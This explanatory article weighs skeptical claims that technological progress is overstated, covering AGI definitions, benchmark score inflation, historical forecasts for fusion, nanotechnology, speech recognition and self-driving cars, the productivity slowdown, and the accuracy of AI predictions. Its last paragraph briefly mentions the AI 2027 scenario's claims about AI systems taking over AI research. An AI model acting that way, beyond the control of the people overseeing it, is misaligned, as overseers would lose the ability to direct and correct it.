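# Is technological progress overstated? Skeptical objections to AGI and emerging technologies, and the replies

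## What do skeptics mean when they say progress is overstated?

Skeptics of technological progress hold that new technologies arrive later, do less or change less than their promoters say. In September 2026 the argument centered on GPT-6 Astra, an artificial intelligence (AI) model from OpenAI. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this model. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The nonprofit ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that Astra usually needed fewer moves than the typical person to solve unfamiliar puzzle games, but declined to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, granted that the model looked like a real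 advance but denied that success in the games proved AGI. All three accepted Astra's game results but disagreed about what they showed.

The complaint that progress is overstated covers at least five claims, and evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others. A few terms make them easier to tell apart.

### The basic terms

An emerging technology is one whose main uses are still promised rather than established. Chatbots already have many users, but much of what promoters expect from AI lies in the future. For example, in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested that autonomous AI scientists would help eliminate all diseases within five to ten years.

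Chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and a model writes its answers one predicted word at a time. People disagree about how much this training can achieve. Hanna and Bender treat word prediction as proficiency at one thing. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the task is special because predicting text well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Companies also surround the model with a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. An AI agent is a model that works through its harness toward a goal over many steps.

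No definition of AGI is generally accepted, but most refer to matching a vast range of human cognitive skills, according to Fortune (2026). That rough idea combines how many kinds of task a system can attempt with how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them almost anything. Depending on which of the two a definition stresses, AI met it several years ago or, as Musser notes, still lacks essential faculties.

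A capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that purpose. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into products, workplaces and daily life. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put a middle step, innovation, between them. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with law firms. Training the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each step can fail or be slow even when the one before it goes well. Narayanan concludes in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful.

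Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind the Astra dispute, puts an agent into a turn-based game without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and scorers compare the number of actions it takes with the median for people who completed the same level. Scores depend on the test conditions as well as the model (Astra's best result was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another). An average score also doesn't measure reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails at the same fifth of the tasks, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing at any task. A user can plan around only the first agent's failures, because they are predictable. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring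 reliability separately from accuracy for similar reasons, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

A forecast is a statement about the future that a later observation can settle. In spring 2026, Brockman said that AGI would come "within the next couple years" (quoted in R&D World), but whether that proves true depends on what he means by AGI. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet at the end of 2024 that is easier to settle, because it specifies ten tasks and anyone can count how many an AI system has managed. A forecast's accuracy can also depend on its subject. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made eerily accurate predictions about the technology, but that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction.

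### Five claims

The simplest complaint is that promoters name a year, the year passes, and the technology isn't ready. Marcus makes this complaint about AI. R&D World quotes him as saying that for a quarter of a century he has heard researchers promise to solve the field's problems next year, with a little more data. The general version is a claim about the track record of every kind of technology, so it applies to a new technology only as far as the new one resembles the old ones. Memorable failures can also easily distort it. A list of dated promises, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, would count against the general claim if most of the technologies on it arrived on time.

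Other skeptics object to the concept of AGI itself. Hanna and Bender argue that the term lacks a precise meaning, refers to no particular imminent technology, and takes on whatever definition suits the people who claim to be building it. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, similarly says that companies adopted the term in the 2010s, first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival human intelligence and later for marketing. Measurements of how fast AI systems improve do not answer this objection to the concept. A definition would answer it if enthusiasts and critics agreed to the definition in advance and then reached the same verdict on the same system.

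Skeptics also claim that test scores overstate what AI systems can do. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, raised this objection when OpenAI revised several of Astra's published figures around the launch. They blamed "benchmaxxing", which Live Science describes as rerunning an evaluation with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power until a peak score appears. Such a score may accurately record the best run, but readers take it for what a customer will get. The claim would be weaker if outside testers reproduced the published scores using fresh tasks, a standard harness and a single run, and if people saw similar success in their ordinary work.

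The claim that present methods will stall is a prediction, usually about scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power and data. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). The word "just" leaves room for language models to be part of a system that does succeed. The same article reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve human-level AI. Those answers came about a year and a half before Astra.

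Marcus has given his critics a claim they can test. Before Astra's release he wrote, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, that he would be surprised if it managed five of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and at the launch he knew of no AI system that had managed any. If a larger model of the present kind completed most of them, his position would be hard to defend. But Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when Astra wrote such models for itself. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as a present method, or each could claim to have won.

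Last, some skeptics expect the economic effects of AI to be slow or small. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that they will be slow. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will unfold over decades. Their reason is that companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes the economy (Kapoor and Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2026). The journalist Derek Thompson notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they never called AI boring or unimportant. Economic growth and unemployment are the natural places to look for evidence against their prediction.

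| Claim | A named holder | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies have arrived later than promised | Gary Marcus, speaking of AI, in R&D World | On a list of dated promises compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, most technologies arrived on time |
| AGI is not a definite thing | Hanna and Bender | Enthusiasts and critics adopt one definition in advance and reach the same verdict on the same system |
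| Tests flatter AI systems | Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, in Live Science | Outside testers reproduce published scores on fresh tasks in a single run, and users see similar success at work |
| Present methods will stall | Marcus | A larger model of the present kind completes most of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage |
| Economic effects will be slow or small | Narayanan and Kapoor, for "slow" only | Economic growth or unemployment moves sharply within a few years of a jump in capability |

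### Why the claims are independent

The people in the table disagree with one another, which is good evidence that they don't share a single position. Narayanan and Kapoor accept large gains in capability. They say their argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, and better technical design can't remove them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers moved toward the normal technology view, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers they might have misunderstood it. The view is about what happens after models become strong, so a weak model doesn't support it.

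Skeptics can also criticize a test while accepting the capability it is meant to show. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In a post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects with public code to copy, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the agents' code. Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the experiment, in the same post, as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

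Marcus accepts the concept of AGI but doubts the methods used to pursue it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that no system has met that standard. They attribute the contrary impression to people confusing benchmark scores with flexibility. An AI system can fall short of AGI only if the term means something, so on this point Marcus is closer to the companies than to Hanna and Bender. He also doesn't think AI has to be general to be valuable. His favorite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of biological molecules.

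Hanna and Bender reject the question that Marcus and Brockman are arguing over. They think AGI names nothing in particular, so it makes no sense to say that anyone is close to it, far from it, or stalled on the way. Neither a record score nor a poor one would affect their argument. But they say promises of AGI helped motivate both a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years and Stargate, a large American investment in AI infrastructure.

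A person can even hold one of the five claims without being a skeptic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares the objection to the word "AGI" but doesn't take it as a reason to doubt progress. Information Age reports that he has called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term" and prefers to talk about a continuous ramp toward superintelligence.

The claims are logically separate, but evidence about one can bear on another. If companies get their scores by picking the best of many runs, those scores are weaker evidence that present methods are still working. Anyone who thinks AGI is undefined but still wants to predict a stall has to say which tasks AI systems will fail at. Businesses may be slow to adopt AI because the systems are too unreliable for the job, or because firms haven't yet reorganized to use capable systems, and adoption figures alone don't show which is the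 cause.

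## Have new technologies usually arrived later than promised?

Some famous technologies came decades late and a few came early, but studies that scored large samples of old forecasts don't show that technologies usually arrive late. They suggest that forecasts are often wrong, which is a narrower complaint than skeptics usually make, and that forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about most other things.

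Whether a technology arrived late also depends on what counts as arrival, since decades can pass between the first laboratory success and everyday use. A forecast of the laboratory success can look badly wrong to a reader who takes it to mean everyday use.

### Four technologies that came late

Fusion power has one of the longest lists of missed dates. A fusion reactor would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would learn to control the reaction within two decades. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looks back on 60 years in the field and recalls that the promised wait for a reactor grew from 10 years at the end of the first decade of research to 20 at the end of the second, and so on.

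Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that the answer is always 30. They took 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and noted how far off each one put fusion. By their estimate fusion was 19.3 years away three decades ago, 28.3 years away two decades ago, 27.8 a decade ago and 17.8 at the time of writing. They count this as progress. But adding each figure to its date gives an expected arrival of about 2012, then 2031, then 2041, then 2041 again. The first date passed without a power plant, and the target stopped receding only in the last decade. The data are also soft. A 1996 paper that mentioned the "always 50 years away" syndrome went into the sample as an estimate of 50 years, and the straight-line trends were not statistically significant (the curved ones were). Takeda is also chief strategist at a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's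 *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*

The National Ignition Facility in California is the only machine that has released more fusion energy than its fuel took in. It did so in December 2022, but the reaction released about a hundredth of the energy that the facility's lasers drew as electricity. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, argues that SPARC, a reactor that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, will be the second machine to release more energy than its fuel takes in. The company once planned to run SPARC in 2025 and now aims for 2027, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*.

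Its rival Helion said in 2021 that its next prototype would produce net electricity in 2024. No fusion experiment had done so by September 2026, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. Helion has also promised Microsoft electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September that the company was hedging on its timeline, though a month later UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment* still gave 2028 as the aim. Helion plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which is a hard route. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center explains that a true energy gain is much easier to get from deuterium and tritium than from any other known fusion reaction, and that nearly seventy years of work have not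 achieved it even with those fuels.

Molecular nanotechnology hasn't arrived at all. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines small enough to build objects by placing molecules exactly where they should bond. He told a US Senate hearing in 1992 that large-scale applications within 15 years would not surprise him.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near the reaction site, and the manipulators, which are also made of atoms, would not all fit. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and could not be released. Drexler replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that he had never proposed fingers. His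 machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react through ordinary chemistry. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell, as evidence that something similar works. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler was proposing machines that work without water, and biology has no example of these.

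The exchange left the main question open. Smalley raised good objections to one design but did not prove that every design must fail, and Drexler had calculations but no working device. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict reliably what such systems could achieve, and called for experiments. Chemists have since built molecular machines that carry out a few programmed steps, but nothing close to an assembler. The word "nanotechnology" came to mean fine particles, coatings and materials, which did reach the market but are not the technology that was originally promised.

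Speech recognition eventually arrived, but by a route its promoters didn't expect. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates was the most persistent. According to a list of his public predictions compiled in 2005, he said at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015.

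The systems of that period used statistical models of how sounds follow one another, with much of the structure designed by hand. Around 2011 researchers replaced a central part of these systems with neural networks, which learn that structure from examples, and errors on a standard test of telephone conversations fell by about a third. Voice assistants were common on phones by 2015, so the last of Gates's dates was about right for simple commands, though with six dates he had a good chance of getting one right. Computers couldn't hold a real conversation until the large language models of the 2020s. A skeptic in 2000 could have been right that the existing methods would stall and still wrong to conclude that the technology wasn't coming.

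Self-driving cars missed their dates by less. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in ride-sharing service by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla's first small robotaxi service, in 2025, began with a human monitor in each car. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 paying passengers could take driverless rides in parts of several American and Chinese cities. If service in one city counts as arrival, self-driving cars arrived about three years later than Brin predicted. But critics can reply that people in the 2010s expected a car that would drive itself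 anywhere, and at the end of 2025 nobody could buy one.

### Two that beat the forecasts

Solar panels became cheap much faster than energy modelers expected. In a 2022 paper in the journal *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how quickly solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

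Whether solar power counts as a failure or a success depends on whose forecast is used. In 1975 the American government set a target of 50 cents per watt for solar modules by the mid-1980s. Adjusted for inflation, modules did not reach that price until about 2010. Solar power was therefore some 25 years behind the government's target, but far ahead of what modelers forecast in 2010.

Gene sequencing has a better record on its technical goals than on its medical ones. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in 15 years for $3 billion. It announced completion in 2003, two years early and under budget, although the hardest 8% of the sequence took until 2022. The cost of sequencing one genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. When President Clinton announced the first draft in 2000, he said it would revolutionize the treatment of most,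 if not all, human diseases. Genome data now guide some cancer treatment and the diagnosis of rare disorders, but they are far from revolutionizing the treatment of most diseases.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy.

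### Is progress as a whole slowing?

Progress could slow down even if every technology arrived on schedule, if fewer important ones were expected. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at forecasts from the 1960s by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Someone writing in 1966 who extended the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little, and Kay suggested that it had misled people about the other areas.

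The economist Robert Gordon made the fullest version of this argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, and many of those changes can happen only once. He relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers, better education and more equipment can't explain. By his figures, it grew 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the growth rate to about 1% for a decade, after which it fell to 0.4%.

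Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked at what progress costs, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of effective researchers

They calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. They then define research productivity as whatever value makes the equation hold, so the equation is true by definition. The evidence comes from how its parts change over time.

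The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which for decades doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity, meaning growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 18. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth also fell by almost half.

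This is weak evidence that technologies arrive late. The chip industry's promise of rising density is one of the best kept in the history of technology, and the industry kept it by spending more. The concern is whether that progress can continue, since no country can multiply its researchers by 18 indefinitely.

One reply is that percentages make the decline look worse than it is. Adding 35% to a chip meant adding about 800 transistors in 1971 and more than a billion in 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors by 2014. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity generally rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If so, a falling growth rate is normal. Across the whole economy, though, each researcher's contribution still shrinks, if less than the percentages suggest, because a steady yearly gain is shared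 among 23 times as many researchers.

Another reply is that the statistics miss much of the progress. A free search engine adds little to measured output, however useful it is. In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up search engines for a year, and the median answer was about $17,500. But people in 1920 would presumably have asked a great deal to give up running water, and the statistics missed that value too. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it got worse at about the time growth fell.

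In 2017, Chad Syverson looked for signs that mismeasurement explained the productivity slowdown and didn't find them. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how heavily a country used digital technology. The output missing from the American economy came to about $3 trillion a year, far more than existing estimates of uncounted value from the internet. Mismeasurement is real, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the slowdown.

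### What happens when someone counts

Fusion and flying cars are well known partly because they are late, so they can't be used to estimate how often technologies are late. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts, and people who doubt it list a few embarrassing ones. A writer looking for 50 failures among 1,000 old predictions could find them whether half the predictions failed or only one in ten did, so readers couldn't infer the failure rate from the list.

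A less obvious bias comes from looking only at technologies that haven't arrived yet, because slow ones stay pending for longer. If promoters announced ten new technologies every decade, and eight arrived after ten years and two after fifty, then at any moment eight quick ones would be pending, along with ten slow ones from the last five decades. More than half of the pending technologies would be slow, although only a fifth of all the promised ones were. Once a technology arrives on time, people stop thinking of it as a promise.

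The remedy is to choose forecasts by a rule before checking their outcomes, as several researchers have tried to do. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used a list of one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) gathered forecasts from many documents and tested which features were associated with accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020.

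| Study | Sample | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for the year 2000 | Eight judges used a five-point scale, and their average had to be "a good prediction" or better | About 45% overall; about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 forecasts that the team could check | The event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length on either side | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
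| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from five sources | A fully tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, anywhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average; 87% for information technologies, 65% for physical ones |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. For a forecast made in 2000 for 2020, Fye and colleagues would accept only an arrival between 2014 and 2026, while Kott and Perconti would accept any arrival by 2020. A technology that appeared in 2010 would be a miss under the first rule and a hit under the second. Kott and Perconti also gave credit for a system that had passed its tests even if no army had bought it. They deliberately separated readiness from adoption, but promoters usually promise both. Their ten judges, all senior civilian technologists for the US Army, scored the forecasts two years before the deadline. The list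 also included opposite forecasts (one author expected airborne laser weapons and another ruled them out), so some were bound to be right.

All of the studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. Albright suggests this is because steady trends in the cost and capability of computers were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate than forecasts from opinion. Trend data gave the best predictions of when something would happen, though experts were best at judging whether it would happen at all.

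The evidence on lateness is mixed. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time a technology would need as often as they underestimated it. This finding, from the most direct test of the skeptics' general claim, contradicts it. The result may make forecasters look better than they were, though, because an event that never happens has no arrival date to compare. Kahn and Wiener's list supports the skeptics. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads their book as implying that 90–95% of the hundred innovations would appear, about twice as many as did. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst misses.

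None of these samples includes technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because failing to foresee a technology is as serious as foreseeing one that never arrives. The omission also biases the count toward technologies that fell short of forecasts. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless telephony and computers as technologies that exceeded expectations. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that factories adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected.

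More data would be of limited help. A 2012 extension of the work by Fye's team checked 1,055 forecasts and still couldn't produce a model that predicts which forecasts will succeed, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Muehlhauser reviewed the same literature in 2019, commissioned a further study, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of it. Old forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, often wrote too vaguely to score, and had little reason to be accurate. There is also no baseline for judging a 76% success rate, which would be impressive if informed people at the time would have managed 40%, but not if they would have managed 75%. These rates are enough to reject the idea that technology forecasts almost always fail, but they don't show how much to discount a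 particular promise.

### Why promoters keep overpromising

Sociologists who study expectations think that promises about a technology affect how it develops. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how this happens. Researchers promise a technology to attract attention and money. Funders accept the promise and turn it into targets and deadlines, which the researchers then have to meet. Other groups join because they don't want to be left behind. By then, people in the field have little to gain from saying that the original date was a guess.

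Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and Antena 3 reports that insiders warn of companies making overly optimistic claims about cost as competition for funding gets tougher. A company that misses a date can still raise money. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reported new investment in Helion a week after news that it was hedging. Investors may also cause overpromising without anyone lying. If ten honest teams estimate a date and investors fund the one with the earliest date, that team will usually have guessed too early.

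But a promise sometimes comes true because people treat it as an obligation. Chipmakers treated the doubling of transistor counts as a schedule and planned their research around it. Governments that believed in solar power subsidized it, which led to larger factories that made panels more cheaply. The theory helps explain why promises are inflated, but it is less useful for predicting which ones will fail.

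The consulting firm Gartner uses a "hype cycle" to describe how expectations for a technology climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover as people find practical uses. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts in 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the stages even roughly as drawn. More than 50 appeared on the charts for only one year. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the whole path, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. The cycle describes some technologies fairly well, but it is a poor forecast, and it is especially misleading when used to reassure people that a technology that has just disappointed them will recover.

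Amara's law, after the forecaster Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It fits speech recognition well, and perhaps the internet. But it doesn't specify how long either run is, so its defenders can always move the boundary between them. If the law held generally, forecasts for 30 years ahead should underestimate progress, but Kahn and Wiener's predicted about twice as much as happened. Supersonic passenger travel and undersea colonies have also fallen short of expectations in both the short and the long run.

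### Choosing the right comparison

A forecaster can judge a new technology by asking how similar ones fared. These similar cases form a reference class, but every technology belongs to many such classes. Helion's 2023 promise to Microsoft, due in 2028, shows how much the choice of class matters.

In the sample that Fye and colleagues scored, about 38% of short-range technology forecasts came true within 30% of their length, which for a five-year forecast means within a year and a half of the predicted date. If Helion's forecast is typical of these, the company has roughly a two in five chance of delivering by the middle of 2029.

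Suppose instead that it is a first-of-a-kind nuclear plant. A recent example is a small conventional reactor in Ontario. The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026) reports that the utility said in 2021 it could be ready as early as 2028, later set a target of October 2030, and in November 2026 gave that up without naming a new date. If Helion slips in the same way, its plant will come in the early 2030s or later. (One reactor is an anecdote, and a proper estimate would need the whole class.)

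If the promise is for fusion electricity, the track record puts the chance of success by 2029 close to zero, because every such promise that has come due has failed. The average in Takeda and colleagues points to about 2041.

The third comparison deserves the most weight for now, because those projects failed to get more electricity out than they put in, and Helion hasn't done that yet either. If Helion managed it in a prototype, its plant would be much more like the Ontario reactor, and the forecast completion date should become years earlier. A reference class is useful when its members share the main obstacle. A forecaster should be able to name that obstacle before looking up the success rate, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever class supports the answer they already had.

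AI is hard to place for the same reason. It belongs to computing, where forecasters have done best and can extrapolate long, measured trends. But promoters who promise the end of disease or a transformed economy are predicting AI's effects, and Wise found effects harder to predict than the technology itself.

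## How accurate have optimists and skeptics been about AI?

Optimists about AI have usually been wrong about when it would replace people, and well-known skeptics have got many of their dated predictions right. But forecasting panels have repeatedly expected too little of AI systems on tests of mathematics and programming. As with older technologies, a fair comparison needs one rule for choosing predictions, applied to both sides. (An optimist here is anyone who expects fast progress, whether or not they welcome it.)

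### Which predictions count

A prediction counts if it has a date, names a specific event, and leaves little room to argue about whether it happened. "AI will transform medicine" and "deep learning has hit a wall" don't count.

A forecast needs more than a date to be checkable. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the latest State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of forecasts with "AGI 2027" but never defines AGI. Most of Benaich's other forecasts are easier to check, and he grades them himself a year later. Of the previous ten, he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. If a forecast has several conditions, he grades it on all of them.

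Forecasters' grades of their own predictions are better than none, but they depend heavily on judgment. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews their own prediction that AI would be able to make a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models rated the prediction as probably having come true early, citing several games on sale that were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had done more of the work on those games than the prediction allowed, but still thought a good setup could meet the standard.

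When a forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, and averages the result over all the forecasts. For a forecaster who says 90%:

the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

the event doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Most famous predictions about AI come without a probability, so a reader can only mark them right or wrong, regardless of how confident the forecaster was.

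### Optimists, from Simon to AI 2027

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Both 1958 predictions therefore took almost four times as long to come true as Simon and Newell had said. The 1965 prediction failed, since no machine in 1985 could do more than a small fraction of human work.

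In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He attributed much of this failure to "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers 30 possible moves at each turn must examine 810,000 sequences to look four turns ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones. Britain ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and the American defense department also reduced its funding.

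People in the field call such periods AI winters. A second one began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied thousands of hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computers. The rules were costly to maintain and failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen, and in 1987 the market for the specialized machines that ran many of these programs collapsed. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan begun in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, ended without reaching its most ambitious goals.

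Researchers and investors had clearly overestimated the methods of the time. But as with speech recognition, the failure of one method was weak evidence that the next would fail. Neural networks, which today's systems use, existed throughout both AI winters and were out of favor for much of that time.

Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to revive neural networks, made the best-known failed prediction of the next period. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

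Both deadlines have passed, and radiologists are in short supply. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had expanded its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

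His narrower version is more defensible, because software does match specialists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists spend much of their time on other things, such as advising doctors and supervising examinations, and hospitals have ordered more scans as reading them became faster. A forecaster who knew in 2016 exactly how good the software would become could still have got the number of radiology jobs wrong.

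The optimists' most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In February 2026 they compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to "more like 75%". For example, in the scenario AI agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says the scenario correctly predicted that agents would disappoint as consumer products while making enormous leaps in research and coding.

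At 65% of the predicted pace, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. That is a real error in the direction skeptics would expect, but a forecast of no progress, or of half the pace that occurred, would have been further off. The self-assessment also covers the least dramatic part of the scenario, because the startling claims, about AI systems that take over AI research, concern 2027 and later.

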